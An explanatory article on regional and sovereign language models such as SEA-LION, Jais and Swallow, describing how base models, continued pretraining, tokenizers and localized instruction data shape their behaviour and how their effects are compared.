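# Regional and sovereign language models: how local alignment data is built and what it changes

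## What regional models are and what they are compared with

A large language model (LLM) generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The best-known models come from a handful of American and Chinese companies, and the American ones are trained mostly on English text. Since about 2023, public institutes, universities and firms in Southeast Asia, the Arab world, Japan, India and elsewhere have been adapting such models to their own languages or training new ones. Many also collect or generate their own alignment data, the examples used to turn a text predictor into an assistant. These examples are instructions with good responses, pairs of responses with a label for the better one, and harmful requests with a suitable reply. Localized alignment data is alignment data made for the language and norms of one country or region. Its effect on a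 model's behaviour is hard to measure because projects rarely change only the alignment data.

### Sovereign and regional models

Governments and companies often call such systems sovereign models, though the term has no agreed definition. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, drew three criteria from its use in policy reports, industry memos and interviews. Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically with public money or close ties to a national AI agenda. The training data come from local sources or are selected to reflect the country's languages, culture and values. Finally, the model's backers present it, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant, mainly English-centred models.

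This definition allows a country to build on an existing model. Chae and colleagues count Typhoon, a Thai model that the company SCBX derived from Meta's Llama 3, as a clear case. They also count Alibaba's Qwen2, because its developers aimed it at Chinese users. Singapore now builds some of its models on later versions of Qwen, so one country's sovereign model can be the base for another's. The third criterion concerns only how a model is presented, and Chae and colleagues found in their own tests that domestic origin alone does not guarantee local understanding.

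"Regional model" is a looser term. It covers models for a group of countries and models that don't meet the first criterion, such as the Hindi model that the US chipmaker NVIDIA adapted from one of its own models.

### Why governments fund them, and when they buy instead

Singapore's S$70 million National Multimodal Large Language Model Programme supports two model families, SEA-LION and the speech-focused MERaLiON. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a senior minister of state, listed the programme's aims as innovation at home and in the region, research capability and AI talent. Tan added that SEA-LION is not a frontier model competing on global leaderboards. In *AI連何時會吃榴槤都懂！新加坡讓巨頭繞不過它*, 何 reports a more commercial argument from Leslie Teo, who leads the project, that sovereignty is about having a choice. Teo argues that a team able to build a model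 from scratch can turn down a foreign supplier who charges too much, and can judge whether a model is as good as its marketing claims.

A programme could achieve most of this even if its model gave exactly the same answers as the foreign original, but it could not gain control over values that way. In Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, David Lam connects the wish for control with an episode in late 2025, when xAI released a Grok feature that let users make sexualised images of women and children without consent. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok until xAI restricted the feature. In February 2026, delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration in Bangkok that treats ownership of model creation as necessary for models to reflect a nation's "languages, cultures, and values". Localized alignment data serves this aim most directly.

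A government can instead pay for access to a foreign company's model. In *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues (some of whom worked on SEA-LION or its Swiss equivalent, Apertus) describe this as the quickest route. It needs almost no hardware, but government data leave government networks and the buyer depends on the seller. They consider it reasonable for routine, non-sensitive tasks, and expect most countries to mix bought and built systems. One hybrid lets a purchased model look up local documents before it answers, so a government can supply some local facts without training a model. Lam worries that a country that builds its own model may not attract enough users to justify the cost when competing with products such as ChatGPT that reached the market first.

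### The main projects

**SEA-LION** (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is a series of models from AI Singapore, the national AI programme, whose *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* dates the launch to November 2023. The team built its first models from scratch but has since used a succession of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) so that others can train them further. Version 3 uses Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 and supports 11 languages, including English and Chinese (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, *SEA-LION*, 2025). Version 4 uses Gemma 3 (Google DeepMind, *AI Singapore*) and Qwen3 (Alibaba Cloud, *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance*, 2025). The 2026 releases include a May model based on Qwen3.6 and a September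 model based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 (*SEA-LION-v4.8*, 2026). A third-party catalogue, LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*, already lists a version 5 for November 2026. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI builds on SEA-LION.

**Jais** is a family of Arabic and English language models from the United Arab Emirates, built by the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), the Abu Dhabi company Inception (part of the technology group G42), and the US chip company Cerebras. An early chat model, Inception's *jais-13b-chat*, had 13 billion parameters. The technical report *Jais 2* (2025) introduces versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained the larger one from scratch with a vocabulary made for Arabic. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches largest Arabic AI model; here's what Jais 2 can do* presents Jais 2 as sovereign AI for the Emirates and the wider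 Arab world.

**Swallow** comes from two laboratories at the Institute of Science Tokyo and from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). It receives public research money from AIST, the education ministry and other sources. The project has always adapted other developers' models. Okazaki's *継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築* lists them, from Llama 2 in December 2023 to Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss in February 2026. Swallow LLM's *Open Japanese LLMs from academic research and development* includes English, mathematics, coding and reasoning among the project's goals, alongside knowledge of Japan.

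India has no single flagship model. Lu and colleagues mention Airavata, a Hindi model from the research group AI4Bharat, and Sarvam-1, which the company Sarvam AI made for the major Indian languages. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Hindi and English model that the BharatGen initiative trained from scratch. Its developers argue that regional representation has to be built into the model's foundations rather than left to the alignment stage, so Hindi makes up 1.52 trillion of the 5 trillion tokens in the first phase of training.

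| Project | Builders | Main languages | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | AI Singapore | Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Malay, Filipino, Tamil, Burmese and others | Own models at first; then Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Apertus and Nemotron |
| Jais 2 (70B) | MBZUAI, Inception, Cerebras | Arabic, English | Trained from scratch |
| Swallow | Institute of Science Tokyo, AIST | Japanese, English | Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, gpt-oss |
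| Airavata | AI4Bharat | Hindi | An existing model, tuned on instructions |
| PARAM-1 | BharatGen | Hindi, English | Trained from scratch |

### From base model to assistant

One question that Chae and colleagues put to their models comes from a traveller on a business trip to Thailand, who has heard that Thais hold some parts of the body sacred and others unclean, and asks how to behave. A simpler version can show what each stage of training contributes. A user asks, in Thai, "May I pat my host's child on the head?" By Thai custom the head is the most respected part of the body, so a stranger should avoid patting the child there.

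The first stage of training produces a *base model*, which predicts text. Its developers run the program over trillions of tokens and adjust the parameters to reduce a loss, −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), which is low when the model assigned high probability to the token that came next. Given the question about the child, a base model might produce an answer or more questions about children, since web pages often contain lists of questions. Whether the custom appears in its output depends on how many pages in the training text mentioned it.

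*Continued pretraining* trains the model further with the same loss, on text in the target language. Training on Thai novels, schoolbooks and forum posts makes the model more likely to produce statements about the head and makes its Thai more fluent. Developers usually mix in some of the earlier kind of data, a practice called replay, to limit how much the model forgets. The model still has no particular tendency to answer questions.

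*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) supplies that tendency. Developers collect instructions paired with finished responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. These examples may be written by Thai speakers, translated from English, or generated by another model. Their origin could matter a good deal for a question of manners, because a translated example keeps the etiquette of the English original and a synthetic one reflects the other model's approximation of Thai politeness.

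In *preference training*, developers train a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better response in each pair. Suppose one response describes a pat on the head as a friendly gesture in any country, while the other explains the Thai custom against it and suggests a smile instead. A Thai annotator would probably choose the second, but an annotator in California with no reason to doubt the first might choose it because it is shorter. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains the model directly on such pairs to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

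An *English-aligned* model is one whose instruction, preference and safety examples are mainly in English. Developers seldom publish the share, so people tend to infer it from the training text as a whole. Chae and colleagues put English at roughly 92 to 95 per cent of the data for GPT-3 and Llama 3, but that figure mostly describes pretraining. There is less evidence about alignment itself. Mark Pereira of AI Singapore says in GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that most global models are "safety tuned" in English, but AI Singapore offers an alternative to those models. The label is also a matter of degree. It fits Llama better than Qwen, and newer general models from all regions cover more languages than their predecessors.

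In real projects, the stages overlap more than this outline suggests. OpenAI released gpt-oss only as a finished assistant, so the Swallow team had to apply continued pretraining to a model that had already gone through alignment. The team's last stage is reinforcement learning that rewards the model for correct answers to mathematics problems, so it adds no Japanese preferences. AI Singapore's continued pretraining mixture for SEA-LION-v4.8 gives the highest sampling weights to instruction data in five Southeast Asian languages. Localized alignment data can therefore affect a model during what is called pretraining, which makes it even harder to tell what later fine-tuning added.

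### Three comparisons

The most obvious comparison is between a regional model and its *unadapted counterpart*, the original developer's own chat model on the same base. This measures the effect of the whole adaptation. Swallow LLM's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) reports that the 20-billion-parameter Swallow scores 13.0 points higher than gpt-oss-20b on JamC-QA, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Japan. The developers credit Japanese training data, which is plausible because nearly half of the 400 billion tokens in continued pretraining were Japanese web text. The comparison is not evidence that the fine-tuning examples in particular helped. Jais 2 70B and PARAM-1 cannot be compared this way because they were trained from scratch and have no unadapted counterpart.

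A *contemporary general model*, meaning a multilingual model of similar size and date without regional adaptation, is the better comparison for a government deciding whether to build a regional model. Ng and colleagues report scores on SEA-HELM, a Southeast Asian test suite that AI Singapore itself created. On its Tamil language tasks, Llama 3.1 8B scores 15.40, and the SEA-LION model built on it scores 43.61. Google's Gemma 2 9B scores 52.28 without regional adaptation. It also outscores the adapted Llama in Indonesian and Thai, but scores lower in Vietnamese. Switching from Llama to Gemma 2 would therefore have raised scores in three of these four languages more than adapting Llama did. Adapting Gemma 2 raised its Tamil score to 58.82.

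Neither comparison isolates the effect of the alignment data. For that, researchers need a *matched-data comparison*, in which they train copies of one base model on different alignment data and keep everything else the same. One copy might get Thai examples written by native speakers, and another the same number of examples translated from English. If only the first copy warns against patting the child's head, and it does so reliably, the difference in data is the cause. These experiments require extra training runs that don't bring a product closer to release. Researchers also often run them on small models, and the results may not hold for a large model with a more elaborate training pipeline.

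Comparing a model's scores across successive training stages is no substitute for a matched-data comparison. Ng and colleagues found that a first round of fine-tuning, mostly on English reasoning, mathematics and code, raised the average SEA-HELM score by 7.9 points for the Llama version and 7.47 for the Gemma version. A second round, with 5 million examples in Southeast Asian languages and about 2.3 million in English, added 8.73 and 10.1 points. The second gain can't be credited to local data alone, because no control model received a second round of the same size in English, and larger models from Google and Alibaba had generated the Southeast Asian examples. More training, a stronger teacher model or the languages themselves could each account for part of the gain. The first round does show that largely English data can lift scores in Southeast Asian languages by nearly as much.

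The latest SEA-LION models differ from their counterparts in even more ways. The 30-billion-parameter version of SEA-LION-v4.8 went through continued pretraining on 150 billion tokens, then SFT together with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own responses and a stronger teacher model provides a training signal at each token. The teacher was a 550-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. Finally, the team merged the resulting model's weights with those of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, another NVIDIA model.

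Even the choice of baseline is open to argument here. The report's headline figure, a rise from 46.06 to 51.57 on SEA-HELM, uses Lightning as the baseline. The model's actual unadapted counterpart is Nemotron 3 Nano, which scores 46.89, so switching baselines barely changes the overall gain. On the Vietnamese cultural tasks, however, the baseline determines whether adaptation appears to help or hurt. SEA-LION scores 50.31, almost 11 points above Nano's 39.48 but more than 12 below the 62.76 of Lightning, whose weights are partly included in the finished model.

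## The base model and continued pretraining

Before fine-tuning a regional model on local instructions, its developers choose a base model, decide how much text in the target language to train it on, and keep or replace the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. These choices affect how well the model writes the language and how much it knows about the region, so it can already differ from its unadapted counterpart before fine-tuning. Researchers need to rule out these earlier causes before crediting alignment data with a model's good local answers.

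### Three starting points

Training from scratch gives a team full control, but few languages have enough text for it. Sengupta, Sahu and colleagues (2023) gathered 55 billion tokens of Arabic for the first Jais model, described in *Jais and Jais-chat*. They added 18 billion by machine-translating English Wikipedia articles and books, then repeated the whole collection 1.6 times to reach 116 billion. Arabic still made up only 29 per cent of the training mixture.

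Jais 2 had 624 billion Arabic tokens, but Arabic's share of the training data hardly changed because adding more Arabic did not always improve the model's Arabic. *Jais 2* reports that a 1:2 ratio of Arabic to English was a good compromise in small-scale experiments. The team raised the ratio to 1:1.5 to use all its Arabic text, and found that this gave better Arabic accuracy than 1:1. For the last tenth of training, it cut Arabic to 20 per cent and doubled mathematics to 40 per cent because that mix slightly raised average scores in both languages. The Arabic tests used for this decision were versions of English ones, so a loss of knowledge about Arab countries would barely have affected the scores.

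Most teams adapt someone else's base model rather than train their own. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) describes the first Swallow models, which were made by training Llama 2 on about 100 billion more tokens, mostly Japanese. SEA-LION-v4.8 applies the same approach to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, and continued pretraining of its 30-billion-parameter version took less than five days on 32 GPUs. This approach saves compute, but the team inherits the base model's tokenizer and the balance of languages its developer chose.

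*Jais 3* (2026) describes six models, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, built on K2 Horizon, a general-purpose family from the same institute at MBZUAI. K2 Horizon had already been trained on Arabic, the second-largest of the 17 languages that together make up about 7 per cent of its pretraining mixture, and roughly a quarter of the text used to train its tokenizer was Arabic. It had also already been post-trained as an assistant, so its way of answering, and any habits of refusal or opinion from that post-training, were in place before the Arabic training for Jais 3 began. The same applies to the Swallow models built on gpt-oss.

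| Model | Starting point | Training tokens | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais (2023) | None | 395 billion | 29% Arabic, 59% English, 12% code |
| Jais 2 | None | About 2.2 trillion | 28% Arabic, 40% general web text, 20% mathematics, 10% code, 2% synthetic |
| Swallow (first version) | Llama 2 | About 100 billion | 90% Japanese, 10% English |
| SEA-LION-v4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano, base version | 150 billion | Southeast Asian instruction data, parallel text, reasoning, code |
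| SEA-LION-v4.8, 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | 33.5 billion | Similar material |
| Jais 3 | K2 Horizon, post-trained | 201.5 billion | 75% new data, mostly Arabic; 25% replay |

### What the mixtures contain

For continued pretraining on Southeast Asian text, the SEA-LION-v4.8 team deliberately relied on material more structured than newspapers and web forums. The team gave heavy weight to instruction data in five languages (Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese), each at a weight of 10. Each reasoning or code dataset got 2.5, and most language pairs in the parallel text (sentences alongside their English translations) got 2.

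The continued pretraining data covers languages unevenly. Thai has no instruction set at the highest weight, only medical reasoning and parallel text, and Filipino has no dedicated data at all. Filipino scores still rose by the end of the full pipeline. AI Singapore attributes any such gain to transfer from other languages and to broader multilingual ability, but the later fine-tuning data could also explain it, since it included Filipino in equal proportion with the other languages. This is one of the few places in the project where alignment data may have produced a gain that continued pretraining did not, but nobody has run the comparison needed to confirm this.

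Jais 3 shows that a team can quickly run out of natural text even in a language with more than 400 million speakers. Arabic web pages and literature make up about 19 per cent of its main mixture. Arabic books from a partner, which the team counts separately, add nearly 6 per cent. Translated and synthetic Arabic makes up about 38 per cent, and replayed data from K2 Horizon's earlier training makes up about 25 per cent. Most of the remainder is English, including finance documents and the English halves of translated conversations.

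Much of that 38 per cent began as English. The team translated 19 subsets of K2 Horizon's pretraining data, covering subjects such as planning and code. It also translated English web pages into four dialect groups, written in Arabizi (Arabic informally written in Latin letters), and used Jais 2 and the Chinese model GLM-5 to translate English conversations into dialects. Such material can improve a model's grammar and its range of dialects, but a translated algebra lesson adds no facts about Egypt or Morocco. Human reviewers checked only 50 short samples of the translated reasoning data, giving them an average score of 4.95 out of 5.

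Cleaning rules also matter, because they can remove the most local text. The Jais team's first list of bad words included a term that appears inside the Arabic word for "customer". A check for common words failed on text with full vowel marks and rejected 56 per cent of a collection of hadith, the reported sayings of the Prophet Muhammad. A standard duplicate detector, run on Arabic Wikipedia, linked 12,706 articles about Moroccan villages as duplicates. The team caught these errors by reading samples of the text the filters removed, and then wrote separate rules for each source.

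The team dropped about 790,000 records from the replay data in which an assistant's turn contained the name of another model. A judge model confirmed that the assistant identified itself as that model, usually ChatGPT, in 27,120 of them. A filter that searches for names would miss any records that carry ChatGPT's manner or judgements without naming a model.

### What a poor tokenizer costs

A tokenizer has single tokens for character sequences that were common in the text used to build it, and splits other sequences into smaller pieces. Llama 2's tokenizer has no token for 猫, the Japanese character for "cat", so it uses three tokens, one for each byte of the character's UTF-8 encoding. A tokenizer built mainly from English text splits text in languages with their own scripts the most.

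SEA-LION-v4.8 keeps NVIDIA's tokenizer, because a new vocabulary would have required changes to the model's input and output layers. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, this tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION one. For example, a Tamil document that would take 25,600 tokens with the earlier tokenizer now takes about 128,000. That increases its share of the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) that the team set for post-training from a fifth to all of it, so a longer document would not fit.

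The new tokenizer splits Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as the old one, so a training budget of 10 billion Tamil tokens covers only as much text as 2 billion did before. Each 8,192-token training sequence holds text that used to fit in about 1,640 tokens. Users are affected too, because a model that generates one token at a time needs about five times as many steps to write the same Tamil answer.

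NVIDIA's tokenizer is not unusual in this. In *OPENSEAL*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) used the tokenizer of the English-language model OLMo 2 to count the tokens in 42.5 million pairs of English and Tamil sentences. The Tamil sentences took 3.7 billion tokens, or about 87 each, and the English sentences took 0.7 billion, or about 16 each. Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet, needed 31 tokens per sentence, compared with 27 for the paired English.

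A bad tokenizer makes a model less efficient, but it is less clear that it makes the model's answers worse. Fujii and colleagues tested this by training Swallow with and without 11,176 additional Japanese tokens. They report a "56.2% token reduction" and a gain of up to 78 per cent in generation efficiency. These figures agree only if the token count fell to 56.2 per cent of its former level, a reduction of 43.8 per cent. The version with the larger vocabulary was also trained on more Japanese text, since both versions used the same number of training tokens. Even so, its question-answering scores moved by up to about 10 per cent in either direction with no consistent pattern, and its summaries got 5 to 15 per cent worse.

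AI Singapore suspects that NVIDIA's tokenizer, which fragments Tamil and Burmese text, limits how well SEA-LION-v4.8 can learn these languages, where it remains weakest. However, the 120-billion-parameter version uses the same tokenizer and improved far more in both languages after training on less than a quarter as many tokens. Fragmented text may slow learning, but a larger model can evidently overcome much of the difficulty.

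K2 Horizon spared the Jais team this problem. Its tokenizer needs 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, while cl100k, an OpenAI tokenizer, needs 4.17.

### Japanese gains and English losses

The first Swallow experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since its base model, Llama 2, was much weaker than current ones, but it measured both the gains and the losses from continued pretraining. The average score on eight Japanese tests rose from 32.0 to 39.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 48.3 to 55.3 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The largest gains came on questions that require knowledge of Japan. On one such set, NIILC, the smaller model's score rose from 34.1 to 59.7. Scores improved fastest over the first 20 billion tokens and were still improving at 100 billion.

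English performance fell, particularly in the smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter model's English average fell from 49.0 to 44.0, and its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 62.7 to 48.4. The 70-billion-parameter model's average fell only from 62.7 to 60.4. Arithmetic improved in Japanese and declined in English to a similar level, which suggests that the model's English reasoning had not fully carried over.

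Developers usually use replay to preserve the base model's older skills. A tenth of Swallow's mixture was English, but Meta had not released Llama 2's training text, so the team substituted public collections. The Jais 3 developers had K2 Horizon's own data, including its reasoning traces and records of tool use. They compared replay shares of 10, 25 and 50 per cent and judged 25 per cent the best balance between learning Arabic and keeping older skills. Access to the base model's data is a practical advantage of building on an open or in-house model, and few sovereign projects have it.

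Replay may also help the target language. *Jais 3* cites work by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who found that leaving English out of the adaptation can weaken a model's performance in the new language and its ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. The loss on target-language text, the usual measure of progress, may not reveal either problem.

Losses still occur with recent models. *JOR-Bench* (2026) compares Qwen3 with the Swallow models built on it, using operations-research problems, which ask for the best plan or allocation under constraints. At 8 billion parameters, Swallow averages 18.7 percentage points below Qwen3 in English and 23.5 below in Japanese, the language it was meant to improve. At 32 billion, the gaps are 13.7 points in English and 7.4 in Japanese. On one dataset of hard problems, however, the larger Swallow model scores 25.6 points higher than Qwen3 in Japanese.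 On another, the results depend on which programming library the models use. Later fine-tuning, rather than training on Japanese text, may explain part of the gap.

### How much Japanese text buys

Any knowledge of Japan that a model gains from continued pretraining requires compute. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates how much compute each developer devoted to Japanese, for a range of Japanese and general models. Takase and Honda, who both work at the Japanese internet company CyberAgent, measured compute as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens.

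Developers rarely publish the share of Japanese in their training data. To estimate it, Takase and Honda had each pretrained model generate 100,000 texts with no prompt and measured the proportion in Japanese. For Llama 2, whose language distribution Meta did publish, the estimated ranking of languages correlated with the published one at 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes.

Scores on Japanese versions of mathematics and general exam questions rose with the logarithm of total training compute, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the compute used for training on Japanese.

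A hypothetical example shows why continued pretraining affects cultural knowledge and mathematics so differently. Suppose a base model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, 1 per cent of them Japanese, and is then trained on another 100 billion tokens of Japanese. Its Japanese training data grows sixfold, from 20 to 120 billion tokens, while its total training data grows by only 5 per cent, from 2 to 2.1 trillion. On a logarithmic scale, the sixfold increase is about 37 times as large as the 5 per cent one. The model should therefore improve markedly on Japanese culture and barely at all on mathematics.

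Most individual models fit this pattern. Llama 3.1 8B scores 30.7 on NIILC, and the Swallow model built on it scores 58.3. Sarashina2.2, which has only 3 billion parameters but was pretrained on a great deal of Japanese, scores 52.0. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat model is more than ten times larger and scores 26.8, almost half as much. Exceptions include a version of Qwen2.5 adapted by the company ABEJA, which improved on culture but fell from 76.0 to 32.8 in Japanese mathematics, and another adaptation, Bakeneko, which got slightly worse on NIILC.

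The trend lines explain only a little more than half of the variation (R² of 0.60 for total cost and 0.57 for Japanese cost). The adapted models came from different teams and had all been instruction-tuned, so alignment accounts for some of the scatter and perhaps some of the trend. None had more than 32 billion parameters.

Takase and Honda conclude that continued pretraining has no cost advantage over training from scratch. Fujii and colleagues had called it the cheaper route, because Swallow beat Japanese models built from scratch by 8.4 to 17.4 points. The two findings can be reconciled because Swallow's average score included arithmetic and translation, where it could benefit from Meta's earlier training. For knowledge of Japan alone, the same amount of computing on Japanese text seems to produce about the same improvement on either route. A public institute that wants a capable general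 assistant still saves a great deal by starting from an existing base model, but that base is unlikely to supply much knowledge of the institute's country.

### Parallel text as a cheaper route

Translated sentence pairs are a way to teach a model a language with fewer tokens. Nguyen and colleagues at the National University of Singapore tested them on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They trained copies of the 1-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens each. A quarter of each copy's tokens were replay data, and only the new text varied. One copy got ordinary text in ten languages of the region, including Chinese, another got only sentence pairs, and three got both in different orders. The copy whose new text was all sentence pairs had the best average score.

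The result also held for OpenSeal, a 7-billion-parameter version trained on 34.7 billion tokens with less than US$12,000 of computing. Nguyen and colleagues measured translation with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. OpenSeal scored 31.12 from English into the regional languages and 38.04 in the other direction, compared with 24.17 and 30.15 for the same base trained on ordinary text. OpenSeal also beat an 8-billion-parameter SEA-LION model whose continued pretraining used 200 billion tokens.

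Proper pairing was essential. When the researchers kept the English sentences but replaced their translations with unrelated text in the same languages, the scores fell to 22.03 and 23.19. Outside translation, the benefit was small. Scores on two of three reasoning tests were practically the same with sentence pairs as with ordinary text. The score on the third rose by 4.6 points, but that test covered only English and Chinese.

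None of these tests covers local customs or history. Parallel text may well be the most efficient way to connect a new language to what a model has already learned in English, but if Takase and Honda are right about Japanese, cultural knowledge requires different text. OpenSeal also had no instruction tuning or safety training, so its results can't show how such a model would behave as an assistant.

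### What is left for alignment data

*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the effect of continued pretraining from that of instruction tuning. Members of the Swallow team fine-tuned both Llama 3.1 8B and the Swallow model derived from it on Japanese or English instruction data, then had GPT-4 grade the answers to a set of Japanese requests from 1 to 10.

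Fine-tuned on Japanese instructions, plain Llama scored 5.64 and Swallow 6.23. Plain Llama tuned on Japanese instructions did about as well as Swallow tuned on English ones. For the general ability to carry out a request in Japanese, fine-tuning in the language could make up for missing pretraining, but for knowledge it could not. Only continued pretraining substantially raised scores on a broader set of Japanese language tasks and the quality of answers about Japanese history, finance and social manners. Instruction tuning alone was enough for role-play, writing and science.

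The experiment is good evidence that instruction data in Japanese does not supply knowledge of Japan, but it does not test whether several hundred thousand examples *about* Japan would. The Japanese instructions were machine translations of English speakers' requests to chatbots, and Google's Gemma 2 wrote the responses. Probably very few concerned life in Japan.

Continued pretraining also seems to affect what later training can achieve. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for writing out their reasoning in Japanese. After 15,000 steps, Qwen3-8B used Japanese in only 6 of 192 reasoning traces, while the Swallow model built on it switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps.

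The same two starting models differ in their moral judgements. On true-or-false questions about everyday situations in Japan, Swallow agreed with the Japanese reference answers 88.3 per cent of the time and Qwen3-8B 70.8 per cent. On a similar test from English-speaking countries, translated into Japanese, Swallow scored 75.9 per cent and Qwen3-8B 72.9 per cent. Swallow's lead was much smaller on the translated test, which suggests that it reflects more than fluency in Japanese. However, this Swallow model had also undergone its own instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, so we cannot attribute the difference in Jinnai's figures to continued pretraining alone.

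Most of a regional model's local knowledge probably comes from this stage, at least in Japanese, where the evidence is best. No experiment here isolates the stage's effect on values or refusals. In the Thai child example, the model most likely has to learn the custom about the head from pretraining text, but fine-tuning could still affect whether the assistant brings it up and how firmly.

Like SEA-LION-v4.8, Jais 3 has no clear line between the stages. Its main mixture contains Arabic chat data, and conversations in Arabic and English make up almost half of the short final phase of its continued pretraining. An experiment that replaced only the final fine-tuning data of such a model would leave much of its localized alignment data in place, and so would underestimate that data's effect.

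## Instruction data: written locally, translated or generated

Developers often mix native-written, translated and generated text, sometimes within a single request-response pair. A model "trained on Hindi instructions" may have learned from questions that a teacher in Lucknow wrote, from a Hindi translation of an American's question about tax returns, or from a Chinese model's summary of an Indian Wikipedia page.

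### Examples that speakers write

Writing examples by hand is slow, so hand-made sets are small. AI Singapore's SEA-Instruct collection is partly hand-made, and Airavata's developers included some native Hindi sets. Pragyaan-IT, a curated set for ten Indian languages, has 22,500 examples. By comparison, the Jais 2 developers used more than 20 million instruction pairs from all sources.

Cost explains much of the difference. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) paid native speakers of Indian languages $2 per item to rate model-written examples. At that price, rating a million examples would cost $2 million, and writing an example usually takes longer than rating one.

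A small set can still be useful if it targets a known weakness. *Jais 3* reports that native speakers typed misspelled questions into an earlier Jais model. The model nearly always interpreted these correctly, except when the misspelling was a real word. Changing one letter in a question about the physical benefits of fasting (*al-siyām*) turned the word into "the hunter" (*al-sayyād*), and the model described the benefits of hunting.

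Speakers then wrote 1,392 seed prompts, 893 with misspellings or false premises and 499 with moral or practical dilemmas. Google's Gemma 4 generated variants of these prompts and wrote all the answers, and three judge models rejected 14.5 per cent of the answers. That left 5,131 examples, which made up 0.007 per cent of the tokens in the fine-tuning run.

Text that people have already published is a cheaper source of human writing. *Jais 2* turned 427,337 Arabic poems, most from poetry websites, into exercises where the model either picks a poem's author, era, genre or metre from several options or writes a poem to a description, such as an era and a genre. For cuisine, it inserted the names, ingredients and steps of recipes into ready-made Arabic sentences. These taught the model to give a whole recipe, list its ingredients or say whether it contains a particular ingredient, with some answers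 ending in the Arabic equivalent of "bon appétit".

The team also made 150,890 Islamic question-answering examples, each with a disclaimer about AI answers, and a set on dream interpretation, which relies on symbols whose meaning varies between cultures. All this material is clearly local, but templates make it repetitive, and training a model to identify whether a stew contains cumin doesn't necessarily teach it how a Syrian cook would talk about the stew.

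Everyday dialect was harder to find. The Moroccan Arabic set has 458,000 examples and the Egyptian one has 1.85 million. Both include existing datasets, material from local Wikipedia editions, and English instructions that the developers machine-translated.

### Translated collections

Developers usually address the shortage of instruction data through translation. Airavata's tuning set of about 385,000 examples comes mainly from English collections and their Hindi translations. IndicAlign combines translated data with existing datasets, crowdsourced prompts and synthetic conversations based on Wikipedia pages about India.

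The reported size of an instruction dataset can be misleading. Chitale and colleagues report 74.7 million pairs in 20 Indian languages for IndicAlign, but about 97 million for just the part based on WordNet, a dictionary-like database. Whatever the correct count, that part makes up most of the collection and is highly repetitive. After they kept only one example per WordNet entry, the whole collection had 7.3 million pairs.

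Ordinary translation software also damages some examples. It may translate the commands in computer code, so that the code no longer runs, or the field names in a data file. Software that translates sentence by sentence can also lose the connections between sentences. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, tried to avoid these problems by having Llama 3.1 405B translate each prompt or response as a whole. They instructed it to leave code, web addresses, formulas and tables unchanged.

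The NVIDIA researchers had a second model score each Hindi translation for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and formatting, and kept only those with full marks on all five. They then checked that each response still suited its prompt. About half the data failed.

The filter made training cheaper but did not clearly improve the results. After fine-tuning and preference training, the model that used filtered Llama translations scored 4.37 out of 5 on open-ended Hindi questions and 55.5 per cent on Hindi instruction following, compared with 4.39 and 57.1 per cent for the model that used all the translations. This kind of filter also cannot change what an example is about, so a question about American college applications keeps its American subject even in a flawless Hindi translation.

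### What translated Hindi adds to English

NVIDIA has also tested whether translated instructions are needed. In *Adapting Multilingual LLMs to Low-Resource Languages using Continued Pre-training and Synthetic Corpus*, Joshi, Singla and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model on 400 billion tokens, half Hindi and half English. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 English examples and found that these alone improved its ability to follow instructions in Hindi. They report that adding translated examples brought no further improvement, and they used only English to fine-tune the finished model.

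Their detailed results are less clear-cut. They tried each combination of English and translated Hindi data in two stages, supervised fine-tuning and then preference training with DPO, on the base model with and without the extra Hindi pretraining. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. In the table, "chat" means open-ended questions and "facts" means factual questions about India, both in Hindi.

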